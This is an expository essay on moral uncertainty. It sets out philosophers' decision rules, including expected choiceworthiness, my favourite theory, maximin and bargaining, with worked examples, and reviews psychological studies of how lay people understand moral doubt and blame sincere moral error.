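# How people act when unsure which moral view is right

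## Moral uncertainty and the rules proposed for acting on it

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view or principle is right. A person can have this doubt while knowing every relevant fact about a choice, including who would gain or lose from each option. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing well under moral uncertainty, most of them taken from the theory of choice under ordinary risk. Psychologists have done much less to find out how people choose when they have never heard of these rules.

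The question of how to act under moral uncertainty divided Catholic theologians in the seventeenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jansenists wanted people to avoid any act with even a slight probability of being wrong. Jesuits were more permissive, and some held that a person could act if the principle allowing the act was at least as probable as the principle against it. Philosophers returned to the question late in the twentieth century, partly through the ethics of abortion. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) still counted only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

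That literature is normative, meaning that it concerns how people should choose. Theisen (2024), in the psychology dissertation *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, found that descriptive theories of how people actually choose under moral uncertainty were still largely missing. People who build AI systems also have a reason to want such a theory. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a plan in which engineers collect people's judgments about simulated moral choices, infer from them what people value, and combine the results into a machine's goal. The inference could go wrong if some of those judgments reflect doubt about values as well as the values themselves.

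### A diner who knows the facts

Theisen describes a restaurant visitor who is thinking of ordering steak. She is certain that the animal had a good life and that the slaughter met current standards, and the example leaves out environmental worries. She is still unsure whether animals have a moral status that would make it wrong to treat them as livestock. Her uncertainty is moral, because nothing more she could learn about the farm would resolve it.

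Now imagine someone at the next table who is quite sure that eating a badly treated animal is wrong and that eating a well-treated one is fine, but who has no idea where the restaurant buys its beef. A call to the supplier would settle the matter. This is factual uncertainty, doubt about what is the case or what an act will bring about, and the literature mostly calls it empirical uncertainty. (Usage varies. Theisen applies "moral uncertainty" to both diners and calls the first one's doubt "normative". Below, the term has the narrower sense that most philosophers give it, doubt about values.)

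People cannot always tell whether their doubt is moral or factual. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman, Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual question, or about what it takes to be a person, a moral one. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be bizarre if she had to settle this before deciding whether to eat chicken, so both kinds of doubt should be treated the same way. Their argument is about how Sophie should choose, and people may in fact react quite differently to factual and moral doubt. The ambiguity also complicates studies, because a participant who reports being unsure whether eating chicken is wrong may have factual doubts, moral doubts, or both.

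Moral doubt can also be about how much weight a consideration deserves, rather than which moral theory is right. Another of their characters, Alice, has £20 and knows exactly what it would do as a donation for malaria nets. But she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she may spend the money on a meal out. This kind of doubt is probably closer to what most people face in daily life than a choice between utilitarianism and Kant.

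### The quantities in the rules

The rules use two quantities, credence and choiceworthiness. Credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1; her credences in rival moral views add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing an option are if a given moral view is right. Szabo and Modgil write c(t) for the credence in a view t, and t(a) for the choiceworthiness of an action a on that view.

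*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses the example of a diner who has credence 0.6 that eating meat is fine and 0.4 that it is morally on a par with cannibalism, and who would enjoy the steak only slightly more than the vegetarian dish. For illustration, the steak might be worth 1 if eating meat is fine and −100 if it is not, and the vegetarian dish 0 either way. Few people have such figures in mind. MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that they do, and think their arguments would still hold with vaguer credences.

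Research on gambles supplies two further terms, risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. A person faces risk when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and ambiguity when she doesn't. Risk aversion is a preference for a surer result over a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher expected value, as when someone takes £45 over a coin toss for £100. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. For example, many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with fifty red and fifty black balls than from an urn whose mix is unknown. Both terms apply to moral doubt by analogy. An option that is excellent on one moral view and terrible on another resembles a gamble whose outcome depends on which view is right. Someone who cannot say how likely she finds either view is in something like the position of a person betting on the second urn. Whether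 people experience moral doubt this way is an empirical question.

### Four rules

The simplest proposal is "my favourite theory", which Edward Gracely put forward in 1996. A person following it finds the view t with the highest c(t), chooses the option a for which t(a) is greatest, and ignores every other view. The diner's favourite view is that meat is fine, so she orders the steak. Under a similar rule, "my favourite option", she chooses the option most likely to be permissible, given her credence in each view. The two rules nearly always agree when there are only two views, but they can disagree when one moral outlook has several variants. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a view that forbids killing one person to save ten, and 0.3 in each of two forms of utilitarianism that require it. My favourite theory forbids the killing, but my favourite option requires it, because the person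 thinks it 0.6 likely that the killing is right.

Neither rule takes any notice of how much is at stake. Maximising expected choiceworthiness does. It weights each view's verdict by the credence in that view and adds up:

EC(a) = c(t₁) × t₁(a) + c(t₂) × t₂(a) + … , for every view the person takes seriously.

The rule selects the option with the highest total. For the diner, the steak comes to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−100) = −39.4 and the vegetarian dish to 0, so she should not order the steak, even though she thinks it is probably fine. With these numbers, she could order it only if her credence in the graver view fell below about one in a hundred.

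The rule does not always favour caution. Theisen considers a gynaecologist whose patient wants an abortion at twelve weeks. The doctor has credence 0.7 that the fetus lacks the moral status that would make abortion wrong, and 0.3 that it has it. Performing the abortion is worth 0 if the fetus lacks that status and −100 if it has it. Refusing is worth −40 if the fetus lacks the status, because it overrides the patient's choice about her own body, and 0 otherwise. Weighted by credence, the totals are −30 for performing and −28 for refusing, so the rule narrowly favours refusing, against the view the doctor finds more plausible. If the −40 is changed to −50, the total for refusing drops to −35 and the rule favours performing the abortion. Theisen acknowledges choosing the figures arbitrarily, but the example shows how much the verdict can depend on them.

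Worst-case choice, or maximin, does not use credences. The person finds the lowest value each option has on any view they take seriously, then chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. The Jansenists' caution was similar. MacAskill and colleagues mention maximin briefly, as an analogy, saying that one might defend it for someone who has no idea what probabilities to assign to the outcomes of a choice. *MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning by language models in several languages, includes maximin in a prompt that lists a few ways to handle moral uncertainty.

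A fourth family of rules treats the doubting person as a group that has to reach agreement. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the analogy of a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt borrow a formula from the economics of bargaining. For two views, the person picks the option that makes this product as large as possible:

(t₁(a) − d₁)^c(t₁) × (t₂(a) − d₂)^c(t₂),

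where d₁ and d₂ are fallback values, standing for what each side would get if the talks broke down. In a real negotiation there is a fact about that. Here there are no talks, and the theorist has to stipulate the fallback.

The choice between these rules can change where money goes. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built an online tool that applies such rules to charitable giving. Its staff filled a simulated parliament with moral views in roughly the proportions that a 2019 survey had found among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. They then applied several rules to the same nine projects, keeping the credence in each view fixed. Under "my favourite theory", the money went to projects against global catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and AI, and bargaining spread it widely.

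### Three options, two views

The rules are easier to tell apart in a small numerical example. Someone has credence 0.6 in view 1 and 0.4 in view 2, and must choose one of three options.

| Option | Worth on view 1 (credence 0.6) | Worth on view 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

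A follower of "my favourite theory" takes A, the best option on View 1, which is the more credible view. B has the highest expected choiceworthiness, at 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. Someone who chooses by the worst case takes C, which can't turn out worse than 5. The two views are assumed to share a scale of value, so that a point on one is worth the same as a point on the other.

C looks like the sensible compromise, and it is easy to imagine people choosing it. But nobody who maximises expected choiceworthiness could strictly prefer C to both of the others, whatever her credences were. Let p be the credence in view 1. Then

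- EC(A) = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- EC(B) = 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p
- EC(C) = 5

B beats C whenever p is below 0.75, and A beats C whenever p is above it. At exactly 0.75 all three options are worth 5, and the rule is indifferent between them. C never beats both A and B because it is worth the same, on either view, as a lottery between them. Suppose someone rolls a die and takes A on a six and B on anything else. On view 1 that lottery is worth (10 + 5 × 4) / 6 = 5 on average, and on view 2 it is worth (−10 + 5 × 8) / 6 = 5. A lottery can never have a higher expected value than the better of its options, so neither can C.

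So a strict preference for C needs another explanation. The person might be focusing on the worst case, or be so averse to moral risk that she gives up 0.6 of a point for a sure 5. She might be unable to settle on a credence. She might think that treating both views evenly is itself right, in which case she holds a third moral view that the table omits. The bargaining formula also gives C if each side's fallback is its worst result among the three options and lotteries are unavailable, but it gives B if the fallback is zero on both views.

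Not every middle option is like C, though. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the woman produces 50 units of welfare for her, giving it all to the chimpanzee produces 100 for the chimpanzee, and splitting it produces 49 for each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. If it counts for nothing, the three options are worth 50, 0 and 49. If it counts in full, they are worth 50, 100 and 98. Expected choiceworthiness is 50 for either extreme and 73.5 for the split, so maximizing it means splitting the medicine, even though Susan can be certain that this is not the best option on either view.

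Splitting the vial is an example of moral hedging, which means choosing an option partly because it is not very bad on any view one takes seriously. A researcher who sees someone hedge can infer little about which rule, if any, that person was following, unless the middle option is one like C, which expected choiceworthiness gives no reason to prefer.

### Direct and indirect evidence

In another case from the same paper, Susan has a single human patient who is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug would cure him completely if he has the first condition but kill him if he has the second. Another would do the reverse, and a third would almost cure him either way. Her choice is much like the one about the vial, with a safe option between two gambles. Here, however, she has no doubt about values. She wants to cure the patient and is unsure only which condition he has.

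An experiment modelled on the vial would give direct evidence if its participants really were unsure how much chimpanzees matter, because they would be unsure about values themselves. An experiment modelled on the drugs would give indirect evidence, because only the outcomes or facts in the moral choice would be uncertain. Indirect evidence is much easier to find. Theisen lists a dozen or so studies of how uncertain outcomes affect moral judgment. These studies are evidence about moral uncertainty only if people handle doubt about values roughly as they handle doubt about outcomes. Philosophers have argued that people ought to do so, but that doesn't show that they do.

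Psychologists often study moral judgment with sacrificial dilemmas, in which participants judge whether to sacrifice one life to save several, and the researchers stipulate the facts. People find these cases difficult and report low confidence in their answers, which Theisen takes as a sign that some of their doubt is about values. This is suggestive, but someone can find it hard to do what she is sure is right, and participants may privately disbelieve the stipulated facts. Unless researchers ask what participants are unsure about, results from these dilemmas are at best weak direct evidence about moral uncertainty.

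### What a description of behaviour has to explain

A descriptive account should first identify whether people respond to how likely they find a view, how much is at stake on it, both, or neither. In the three-option example, suppose a person's credence in view 1 rises from 0 to 1. If she follows "my favourite theory", she chooses B at first and switches to A at 0.5. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she switches from B to A at 0.75. If she goes by the worst case, she chooses C throughout. The first two rules predict different choices only between 0.5 and 0.75, so a study using these options could not distinguish them if nearly all its participants were 90 per cent confident in one view.

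Measurement is the harder problem, because credence and stakes enter the formula for expected choiceworthiness only as a product. A credence of 0.4 in a view on which an act is worth −100 contributes −40 to the total, and so does a credence of 0.8 in a view on which it is worth −50. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether a person had a lower credence in a view that condemns the act more strongly or a higher credence in one that condemns it less. Theisen makes a related complaint about current methods in moral psychology. They estimate how much weight people give to moral rules and to consequences, but they don't separate how important people think a consideration is from how sure they are of it. Findings that people like compromises have the same problem. Some people may pick the middle option because they are convinced that it is right, and others because they can't decide which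 extreme is right. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to measure credence independently of choice, or change either credence or stakes while holding the other fixed.

The rules all assume a person who will choose from a fixed list of options. An account of how people act also has to cover those who put the decision off, ask a friend, or use their doubt as a reason to do what they wanted to do anyway.

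Comparing people's behaviour with the rules proposed for moral uncertainty can be useful even though philosophers have not agreed on one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that no existing proposal "commands widespread assent", and Davis (2025), in *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, calls the evidence for particular approaches weak. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that a person's moral doubts have any bearing on what she ought to do. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, gives one reason for the comparison: the study of judgment is an applied field that aims to improve decisions, and it can't do that without some criterion for a good one. But a rule can be useful before anyone has shown it to be correct, provided it is definite enough to measure how behaviour departs from it. In research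 on gambling, economists had a precise rule, maximising expected utility, and psychologists recorded where people broke it. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes the pattern of these departures. Their description would hold even if expected utility turned out to be the wrong standard for rational choice.

A departure here is a pattern of choice that a particular rule does not allow. The person who strictly prefers C departs from expected choiceworthiness and from "my favourite theory", but follows worst-case choice. The arithmetic cannot show whether she has made a mistake.

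## Whether ordinary people have moral uncertainty, and what they take it to be

For decades, people have written to newspaper columns and called radio shows with moral questions about their own lives. Theisen mentions people who wonder what they owe an abusive parent, what is fair between partners with unequal incomes, or whether they would be justified in breaking a law. At least some of them are very likely morally uncertain. But someone who asks what she owes her father may also be unsure about a fact, such as whether he has changed, and her letter may not separate the two doubts.

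Psychologists who measured people's confidence in their moral judgments mostly did not separate doubt about facts from doubt about values either. In *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, Theisen and Germar (2024) developed a questionnaire that tries to separate them, though its name, the Moral Uncertainty Scale, covers both. Their results are direct evidence that people have doubts about values. The results don't show how people act on those doubts, because the participants only judged and rated cases.

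### A questionnaire for two kinds of doubt

Theisen and Germar started with 41 statements, 17 about missing facts or unclear consequences and 24 about values. Nine philosophers who had published on moral uncertainty rated how well each statement fitted its purpose. Ten people without philosophical training then thought aloud while answering. Some philosophers worried that the word "facts" might suggest moral facts, but none of the interviewees took it that way.

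Each participant described a situation they had lived through or heard about in which they still wondered what would have been right. The instructions suggested examples, such as whether to help a struggling classmate cheat in an exam. Most moral psychology studies would have given everyone the same dilemma, but using a different case for each person meant that the results could not depend on the peculiarities of a single story.

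Most participants could describe a case of moral uncertainty when asked. Of the 313 who passed the first quality checks, only 26 described a case with no moral side to it or no uncertainty in it. Further exclusions left 265 participants, recruited through German universities and about 25 years old on average. So moral doubt of some kind seems to be familiar, at least to young and educated Germans. These results don't show how often they have it, because the instructions asked for an example.

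The participants then rated each statement as it applied to them on a seven-point scale. Theisen and Germar used factor analysis to look for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and found three reliable groups. One was about lacking information ("I would need more facts to make a decision in this situation"), another about unclear consequences, and the third about values ("I am unsure how to apply my moral concepts to this situation"). The two factual groups correlated with each other at 0.64, and with the values group at 0.47 and 0.44. People with one kind of doubt therefore tend to have the others, but many who lack facts are not especially torn about values.

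One statement, which tested for moral uncertainty almost exactly as philosophers define it, was that the participant would still have great doubts about how to judge the case even if they knew everything about the situation. Answers to it correlated with the other answers about values and hardly at all with the answers about facts. They varied widely around an average of 3.5, a little below the middle of the scale, so some participants evidently expected their doubts to remain with full information and others did not.

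The final scale leaves out that statement because it was statistically less useful for distinguishing people with much doubt from people with little. One statement it includes, "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action", averaged 5.1. But a person could agree with that because she has conflicting arguments about the facts, not about morality. The final scale probably ranks people better than the discarded statement does, but measures moral uncertainty less purely.

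Theisen and Germar dropped two further groups of statements because the answers within each fell just short of the cut-off for consistency. One group included doubts about whether an act is a moral matter at all, and about which of its features count morally. These doubts are close to that of the diner in the first section, who does not know whether animals have a moral status that matters. Theisen concludes from the overall pattern that lay people's moral uncertainty is mostly conflict between considerations they already accept, and less often doubt about a single moral claim. The conclusion may be right, but the method favoured it. As Theisen and Germar point out, dilemmas come to mind first when someone asks for a difficult moral case, and a person who wasn't sure that something was a moral issue might not have offered it as one.

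### How well the scale keeps them apart

For their second study, which they preregistered, Theisen and Germar wrote the scenarios themselves. Each of 402 participants read eight of them, four about an oil ship in distress and four about a company responding to public criticism. In the simplest company scenario, one climate policy is known to be 45 per cent effective and the other 15 per cent, so the choice is easy. In the second, the facts are uncertain because one policy is known to be 15 per cent effective, while the other has a questionable effectiveness of 40 per cent. In the third, the facts are clear but the company must choose between protecting the climate and protecting its workers' safety. The fourth combines a conflict of values with doubtful effectiveness.

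The three groups of statements appeared again. On a good scale, uncertain facts in the scenario should also raise the factual score, and a conflict of values should raise the score for values. The scores below are calculated from the coefficients Theisen and Germar report for the company scenarios. Participants answered on a six-point scale, and higher scores mean more doubt.

| Scenario | Doubt about facts | Doubt about values |
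|---|---|---|
| Facts certain, no conflict of values | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Facts uncertain, no conflict of values | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Facts certain, values in conflict | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Facts uncertain, values in conflict | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Each score responded more to the change meant to affect it than to the other change, as Theisen and Germar had predicted. But making the facts uncertain raised the score for doubt about values by 1.35 points, almost as much as the 1.57 points from introducing a conflict of values. A score of 3.2 for doubt about values could therefore come from a participant who was torn between two values or from one who had just read about a policy that might not work.

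Theisen and Germar trace much of this to general doubt, which raises every score. When they adjusted for how certain people were overall, a conflict of values raised the score for values by 0.56, and uncertain facts raised it by 0.24. The score for facts then responded to uncertain facts and hardly at all to conflicts of value. They recommend that other researchers make the same adjustment. But the scenarios were meant to make people less certain, so adjusting for certainty removes part of the effect under study, and what is left depends on the statistical model.

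Some of the leakage may not be measurement error. Theisen and Germar cite the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, who argues that when nobody can resolve a factual uncertainty, how one ought to act under it is a question about values. For example, a company that must choose between a policy that certainly achieves a little and one that may achieve much more faces a moral question about which risks it is right to take.

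Both scores in the last row of the table are slightly lower than their highest values elsewhere. This is odd, because one would expect people to be most doubtful when the facts are unclear and the values conflict. Perhaps doubts about whether the climate policy would work gave people a reason to prefer the safety policy, which made the conflict easier to settle. If so, adding factual uncertainty to a moral dilemma can reduce moral uncertainty, which would make it harder to learn about either kind of uncertainty from studies of the other.

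Doubt about values seems more closely tied to people's overall hesitation than doubt about facts. In the participants' own cases, overall moral certainty correlated at −0.56 with the score for doubt about values and at −0.35 with a combined score for factual doubt. In the researchers' scenarios, the correlations were −0.83 and −0.71, so strong that the values scale was measuring something close to plain uncertainty about the verdict.

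In the doctoral thesis *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale*, Jabarian (2023) set out to establish moral uncertainty as an empirical fact, using ethics and the philosophy of language to design the Normative Uncertainty Survey. Jabarian prepared the survey through focus groups with US citizens, further groups with philosophers, psychologists and economists, and interviews with policymakers from the Brookings Institution, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. This preparation makes sense because people can disagree about what it means to be unsure whether something is wrong.

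### What people think they are unsure about

Rules that use credences in moral views seem to require that moral views can be true. Many philosophers who work on these rules are moral realists, or write as if they were. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Theisen writes that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say their work assumes some form of realism.

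Most lay people don't appear to share the assumption that moral questions have objective answers. Theisen's review of earlier research finds that the public is largely anti-realist, although answers vary between people, issues and ways of asking. The same person may think that slavery is objectively wrong but that the ethics of eating meat depends on one's culture.

The alternatives to realism imply different accounts of moral doubt. Suppose someone is unsure whether a state may limit immigration. A realist would say that she doesn't know the moral facts. A cultural relativist, who thinks that a society's standards make moral claims true, would say that she doesn't know what her society's standards imply. An individual relativist, who thinks that a person's own values make moral claims true, would say that she is unsure about her own values. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgments express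 attitudes such as desires or intentions and are neither true nor false. On their view, she might be ambivalent, wanting a country to control its borders and also wanting people to be free to move.

Theisen presented these readings to participants in two studies published in 2023. The participants, 182 in the first study and 183 in the second, came mostly from university mailing lists. They considered someone who was unsure about a moral issue, such as immigration, and picked the description that best fit that person's doubt. The percentages are shares of all the answers about moral issues, so they do not measure how many people held each view consistently.

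| What the doubt is about | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| The objectively correct answer | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| The answer that is correct by the standards of society | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| The person's own view | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| Nothing that has a correct answer; the person has conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |

Realist readings were in the minority in both studies. The share of people choosing ambivalence fell by half between the studies, probably mainly because the wording of that option changed. In the first study, it mentioned only conflicting feelings, intentions, emotions or attitudes, which a realist can have too. For the second, Theisen added that the doubt was not about which answer is correct.

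As one would expect, participants in both studies who said that a moral question had an objective answer were more likely to interpret doubt about it as doubt about an objective fact. The association was moderate (0.33 in the first study and 0.23 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1).

It is less clear how settled those broader views are. Theisen asked participants for the best metaphor for what makes an answer correct, had them choose between short statements of the rival theories, and asked whether one, both or neither of two people who disagreed was right. The three measures agreed only moderately. Some participants who chose a relativist theory said that neither side of the disagreement was correct or incorrect, which is the answer a non-cognitivist should give. Perhaps many people have no fixed theory of what makes moral claims true, and form an answer when a researcher asks.

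Theisen also asked participants to imagine being unsure and to say what they would do about it. In the second study, the most common answers were reflecting on one's own views (35.6 per cent) and listening to experts, for example from science or philosophy (33.3 per cent), followed by listening to opinions from society (19.0 per cent) and gut feeling (8.9 per cent). Only 3.2 per cent of answers were that the doubt could not be deliberately reduced.

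The appeal of experts is surprising, since so few answers treated moral doubt as doubt about objective facts. Some participants may have been thinking of factual questions, such as what immigration does to wages. Theisen acknowledges that people could have misread the tasks this way, which would have inflated the number of realist answers. But someone who wants to know her own values can also learn from others. For example, she may learn more about whether she minds eating meat by reading about animals than by examining her feelings.

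### Whether the philosophers' rules still apply

Theisen advises experimenters against asking participants how likely a moral theory is to be correct, or describing moral doubt in percentages, because people who don't believe in moral facts may misunderstand the question or find it meaningless. Following this advice would make the rules in the first section harder to test, since it is hard to separate credence from stakes without measuring credence.

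The rules could still describe how such people think. In the second study, 83 per cent of responses described doubt about a question that has a correct answer, even if most located that answer in a society or a person. Someone who thinks this way can have a credence, such as a 40 per cent credence that her own deepest values, fully worked out, would condemn the steak. The philosopher Dan Moller, whom Theisen cites, defends caution about moral error on the ground that people have reason to worry about acting against their own deepest values. The calculations don't require realism, though realism may make the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty more natural.

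Cultural relativists' moral doubt is hard to classify. If a third of the answers treat moral doubt as doubt about society's standards, then those participants are partly unsure what other people accept, which a good opinion poll could help to settle. A study could record this as moral uncertainty although the participant is unsure about a social fact. Her behaviour might then look like ordinary caution about what others think.

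Ambivalence is harder to fit into the formulas. A person who feels strongly both ways does not necessarily divide her belief between two claims, so there may be no credence for a researcher to measure. She could still weigh one concern against the other, but the weights would be strengths of attitude. The evidence on whether moral doubt is more than ambivalence is mixed. Theisen and Germar compared their scale with an established questionnaire that separates not knowing what one's attitude is from not being sure that it is correct. Doubt about values correlated more strongly with the second (0.77 against 0.71), which they take to show that moral doubt is more than ambivalence. But the difference is small, and both correlations fell below 0.3 after they adjusted for overall certainty.

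Theisen's samples were younger and better educated than the public, and the tasks forced people to choose among interpretations that few of them had probably considered before. How people define moral doubt may also have little to do with how they reason when they have it. Theisen thinks the two are probably related but not the same. None of these studies measured what people choose to do when they are morally unsure.

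### Blaming people who were sincerely wrong

A different challenge concerns whether lay people think a person's moral beliefs affect what she should do. Rules such as maximising expected choiceworthiness assume that they do, which some philosophers dispute. Theisen and the philosopher James Andow approached the question through blame. They studied moral ignorance, which they define as being certain of a false moral view. This is the extreme case, with a credence of 1 in the wrong view and 0 in the right one. They reasoned that if an agent's own moral beliefs determine what she ought to do, a sincere mistake might be expected to excuse her.

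The 251 participants first went through a list of 39 everyday actions and picked five they found wrong. They then read about people who often did these things, for example "Nick often eats meat", and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible and blameworthy each person was and how much reproach the person deserved. After that, they learned something about the person's moral beliefs and could revise their ratings.

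In four of the five cases, they learned that he thought the action permissible. The descriptions varied in whether he had thought carefully about the question, by considering arguments and examining his own intuitions, and in whether the moral evidence around him, such as other people's testimony, had pointed towards the false view. In the fifth case, a control, nobody knew whether he thought the action acceptable.

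On average, participants did not treat sincere belief as an excuse. When they learned that Nick saw nothing wrong in what he did, their blame changed by an average of −0.08 points on a scale that allowed changes of up to 100 points in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.96 to 0.77) is narrow enough to rule out an average effect of any importance. In the control case, blame fell by 1.5 points.

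Theisen and Andow had expected blame to fall most for someone who had thought carefully but whose surroundings had misled him. Blame fell, but not significantly more than in the control (the difference was 0.15 of a standard deviation). The effect was also less than a quarter of the reduction Monroe and Malle found in 2019 when participants learned that someone had acted unintentionally. When the evidence had not been misleading, blame rose slightly compared with the control.

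However, the less participants blamed a person for holding his moral view, the more they reduced their blame for what he did. This accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in how much their judgements of blame changed. But participants hardly ever thought that someone was blameless for his view. Even for the most difficult moral issues, blame for the belief was around 60 out of 100, as estimated by the statistical model. Theisen and Andow conclude that blameless moral ignorance might excuse in principle, but that their descriptions did not lead participants to see the ignorance as blameless.

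In experiments from 2010 and 2014, which Theisen and Andow discuss, Faraci and Shoemaker told participants about a dictator's son and a racist whose upbringing had given them terrible moral views. Participants blamed them less than people who held the same views without such a childhood. But participants may have been responding to the bad childhood itself, so Theisen and Andow used ordinary people and ordinary actions.

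### From blame to choice

Theisen cautiously suggests that lay people may not share the idea that moral beliefs affect what a person ought to do. If they don't, Theisen doubts that it would be useful to ask which strategies for moral uncertainty they approve of. The argument is that, if moral beliefs matter at all, someone who is certain that physical punishment belongs in a child's education has a stronger reason to use it than someone who is 80 per cent sure. So if certainty does not excuse using it, being 80 per cent sure should not either.

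That may be true of excuses, but the rules for moral uncertainty also cover reasons to hold back. The parent who is 80 per cent sure has a 20 per cent credence that hitting a child is seriously wrong. If the wrong would be more than four times as bad as the punishment is good, then under maximising expected choiceworthiness she should not do it. The certain parent has no such doubt, so a participant could consistently blame him and think that the doubtful parent should give weight to hers. And if the result counted against acting on one's moral beliefs, it would count against "my favourite theory" as much as against maximising expected choiceworthiness, because under both rules the certain parent should go ahead.

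Some evidence suggests that people care about an agent's moral beliefs when those beliefs condemn the act. Theisen and Andow describe experiments by Schwartz and Inbar from 2023, in which participants judged everyday wrongs. Participants judged an act no less wrong when the agent believed it was permissible, but more wrong when the agent knew it was impermissible. Schwartz and Inbar did not test partial belief, but if the same pattern holds there, lay people may think that serious doubt about an act gives someone a reason to refrain, while not accepting her confidence that it is permissible as a defence.

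It is also risky to infer what a person ought to do from whether she is blamed. Someone can act reasonably given her beliefs and still deserve blame for holding them. Blame for the view was associated with blame for the act, which suggests that participants reasoned partly in this way. Theisen accepts that philosophers dispute the connection between blame and what a person ought to do, and that people who are certain of a bad moral view may also be blamed for the character it seems to reveal. Admitting to being unsure reveals something different about a person's character.

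The design also limits what the study can show about doubt, because participants judged only actions they had already picked out as wrong. They were mostly confident in that view, and they were judging someone who disagreed with it. They might have been more lenient about an issue on which they were undecided, and how they would choose on such an issue themselves is a separate question.

A closer test would describe two people who eat meat, one with no doubts about it and one who thinks it 30 per cent likely to be seriously wrong. Participants would say what each person should do, separately from how much blame each deserves. Theisen recommends that future studies describe doubt as well as ignorance. But even if lay people turned out to think that moral doubt is irrelevant to what one should do, those with doubts about eating meat would still have to decide whether to eat it.

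## The view that people follow the one moral theory they find most plausible

Someone unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat could follow the rule called "my favourite theory", which tells her to act on the view of animals she finds most plausible. Gustafsson (2022) writes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people handle moral uncertainty this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory recommends. Gustafsson offers no data for this. Few people outside philosophy describe themselves by a moral theory, though a person can follow the rule without having a name for her view.

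### Why someone might follow only one view

The main argument for following the most plausible moral theory is that rival theories have no common scale. In *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, Gracely (1996) considers a person who is deciding whether to do something that is mildly right according to the ethical system she finds most plausible, but seriously wrong according to a less plausible one. Gracely argues that the seriousness of the wrong should not deter her, because the two systems differ too much in how they describe ethics for anyone to compare the strength of their verdicts. She should therefore act on the system she finds most defensible.

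Total and average utilitarianism show how hard it is to compare amounts of value across moral theories. Total utilitarians aim to increase total well-being, and average utilitarians aim to increase the average. In a population of a billion, a policy that gives everyone one extra unit of well-being adds a billion to the total and one to the average. If a unit of each counts the same, average utilitarianism will hardly ever affect a decision, even for someone who thinks it is probably right. Gustafsson thinks any other exchange rate would be arbitrary too. "My favourite theory" doesn't need an exchange rate, because people who follow it act only on the theory they find most plausible.

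Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended "my favourite theory" in 2014, also argued that it protects people from value pumps. In a value pump, a rule recommends each of a series of choices that together leave a person worse off by her own standards. "My favourite option", the rule of doing what is most likely to be right, can lead to this. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a view that ranks A above B above C, 0.3 in a view that ranks B above C above A, and 0.3 in a view that ranks C above A above B. She then has credence 0.7 that A is better than B, 0.6 that C is better than A, and 0.7 that B is better than C. If she starts with B and follows "my favourite option", she will pay a little to swap it for A, then for C, then for B again. Under "my favourite theory" she would stop at A, because she would use the first ranking throughout.

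The rule may also appeal to people who value integrity. A diner who thinks eating meat is probably fine, and still orders the vegetarian dish, is acting on a view she thinks is probably false. But her doubts are beliefs too, and it isn't obvious that integrity requires her to act as if she had none. Following a single view also rules out hedges such as splitting the vial of medicine between the woman and the chimpanzee, because splitting it is not the best option on either view.

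### How many theories someone has

MacAskill and colleagues object that what "my favourite theory" recommends depends on how one counts theories. They imagine someone with credence 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The versions differ in how much more it matters. If utilitarianism permits an act and all 98 versions forbid it, the rule recommends the act, although the person is 98 per cent sure that it is wrong.

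Gustafsson and Torpman had proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This doesn't help here, because the versions of prioritarianism might disagree about some later choice. Gustafsson replies that if the 98 versions clearly belong together, there must be a better way of counting, and the rule could adopt it. If they don't, the objection depends on the idea that one should do what is most likely to be right, which leads to the circular trades above.

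This is a problem for describing behaviour as well. Someone might object to eating meat both because animals suffer and because killing them violates their rights. Whether "meat is fine" is her favourite view could depend on whether she treats these objections as one view or two.

### A plan that is worse on every view

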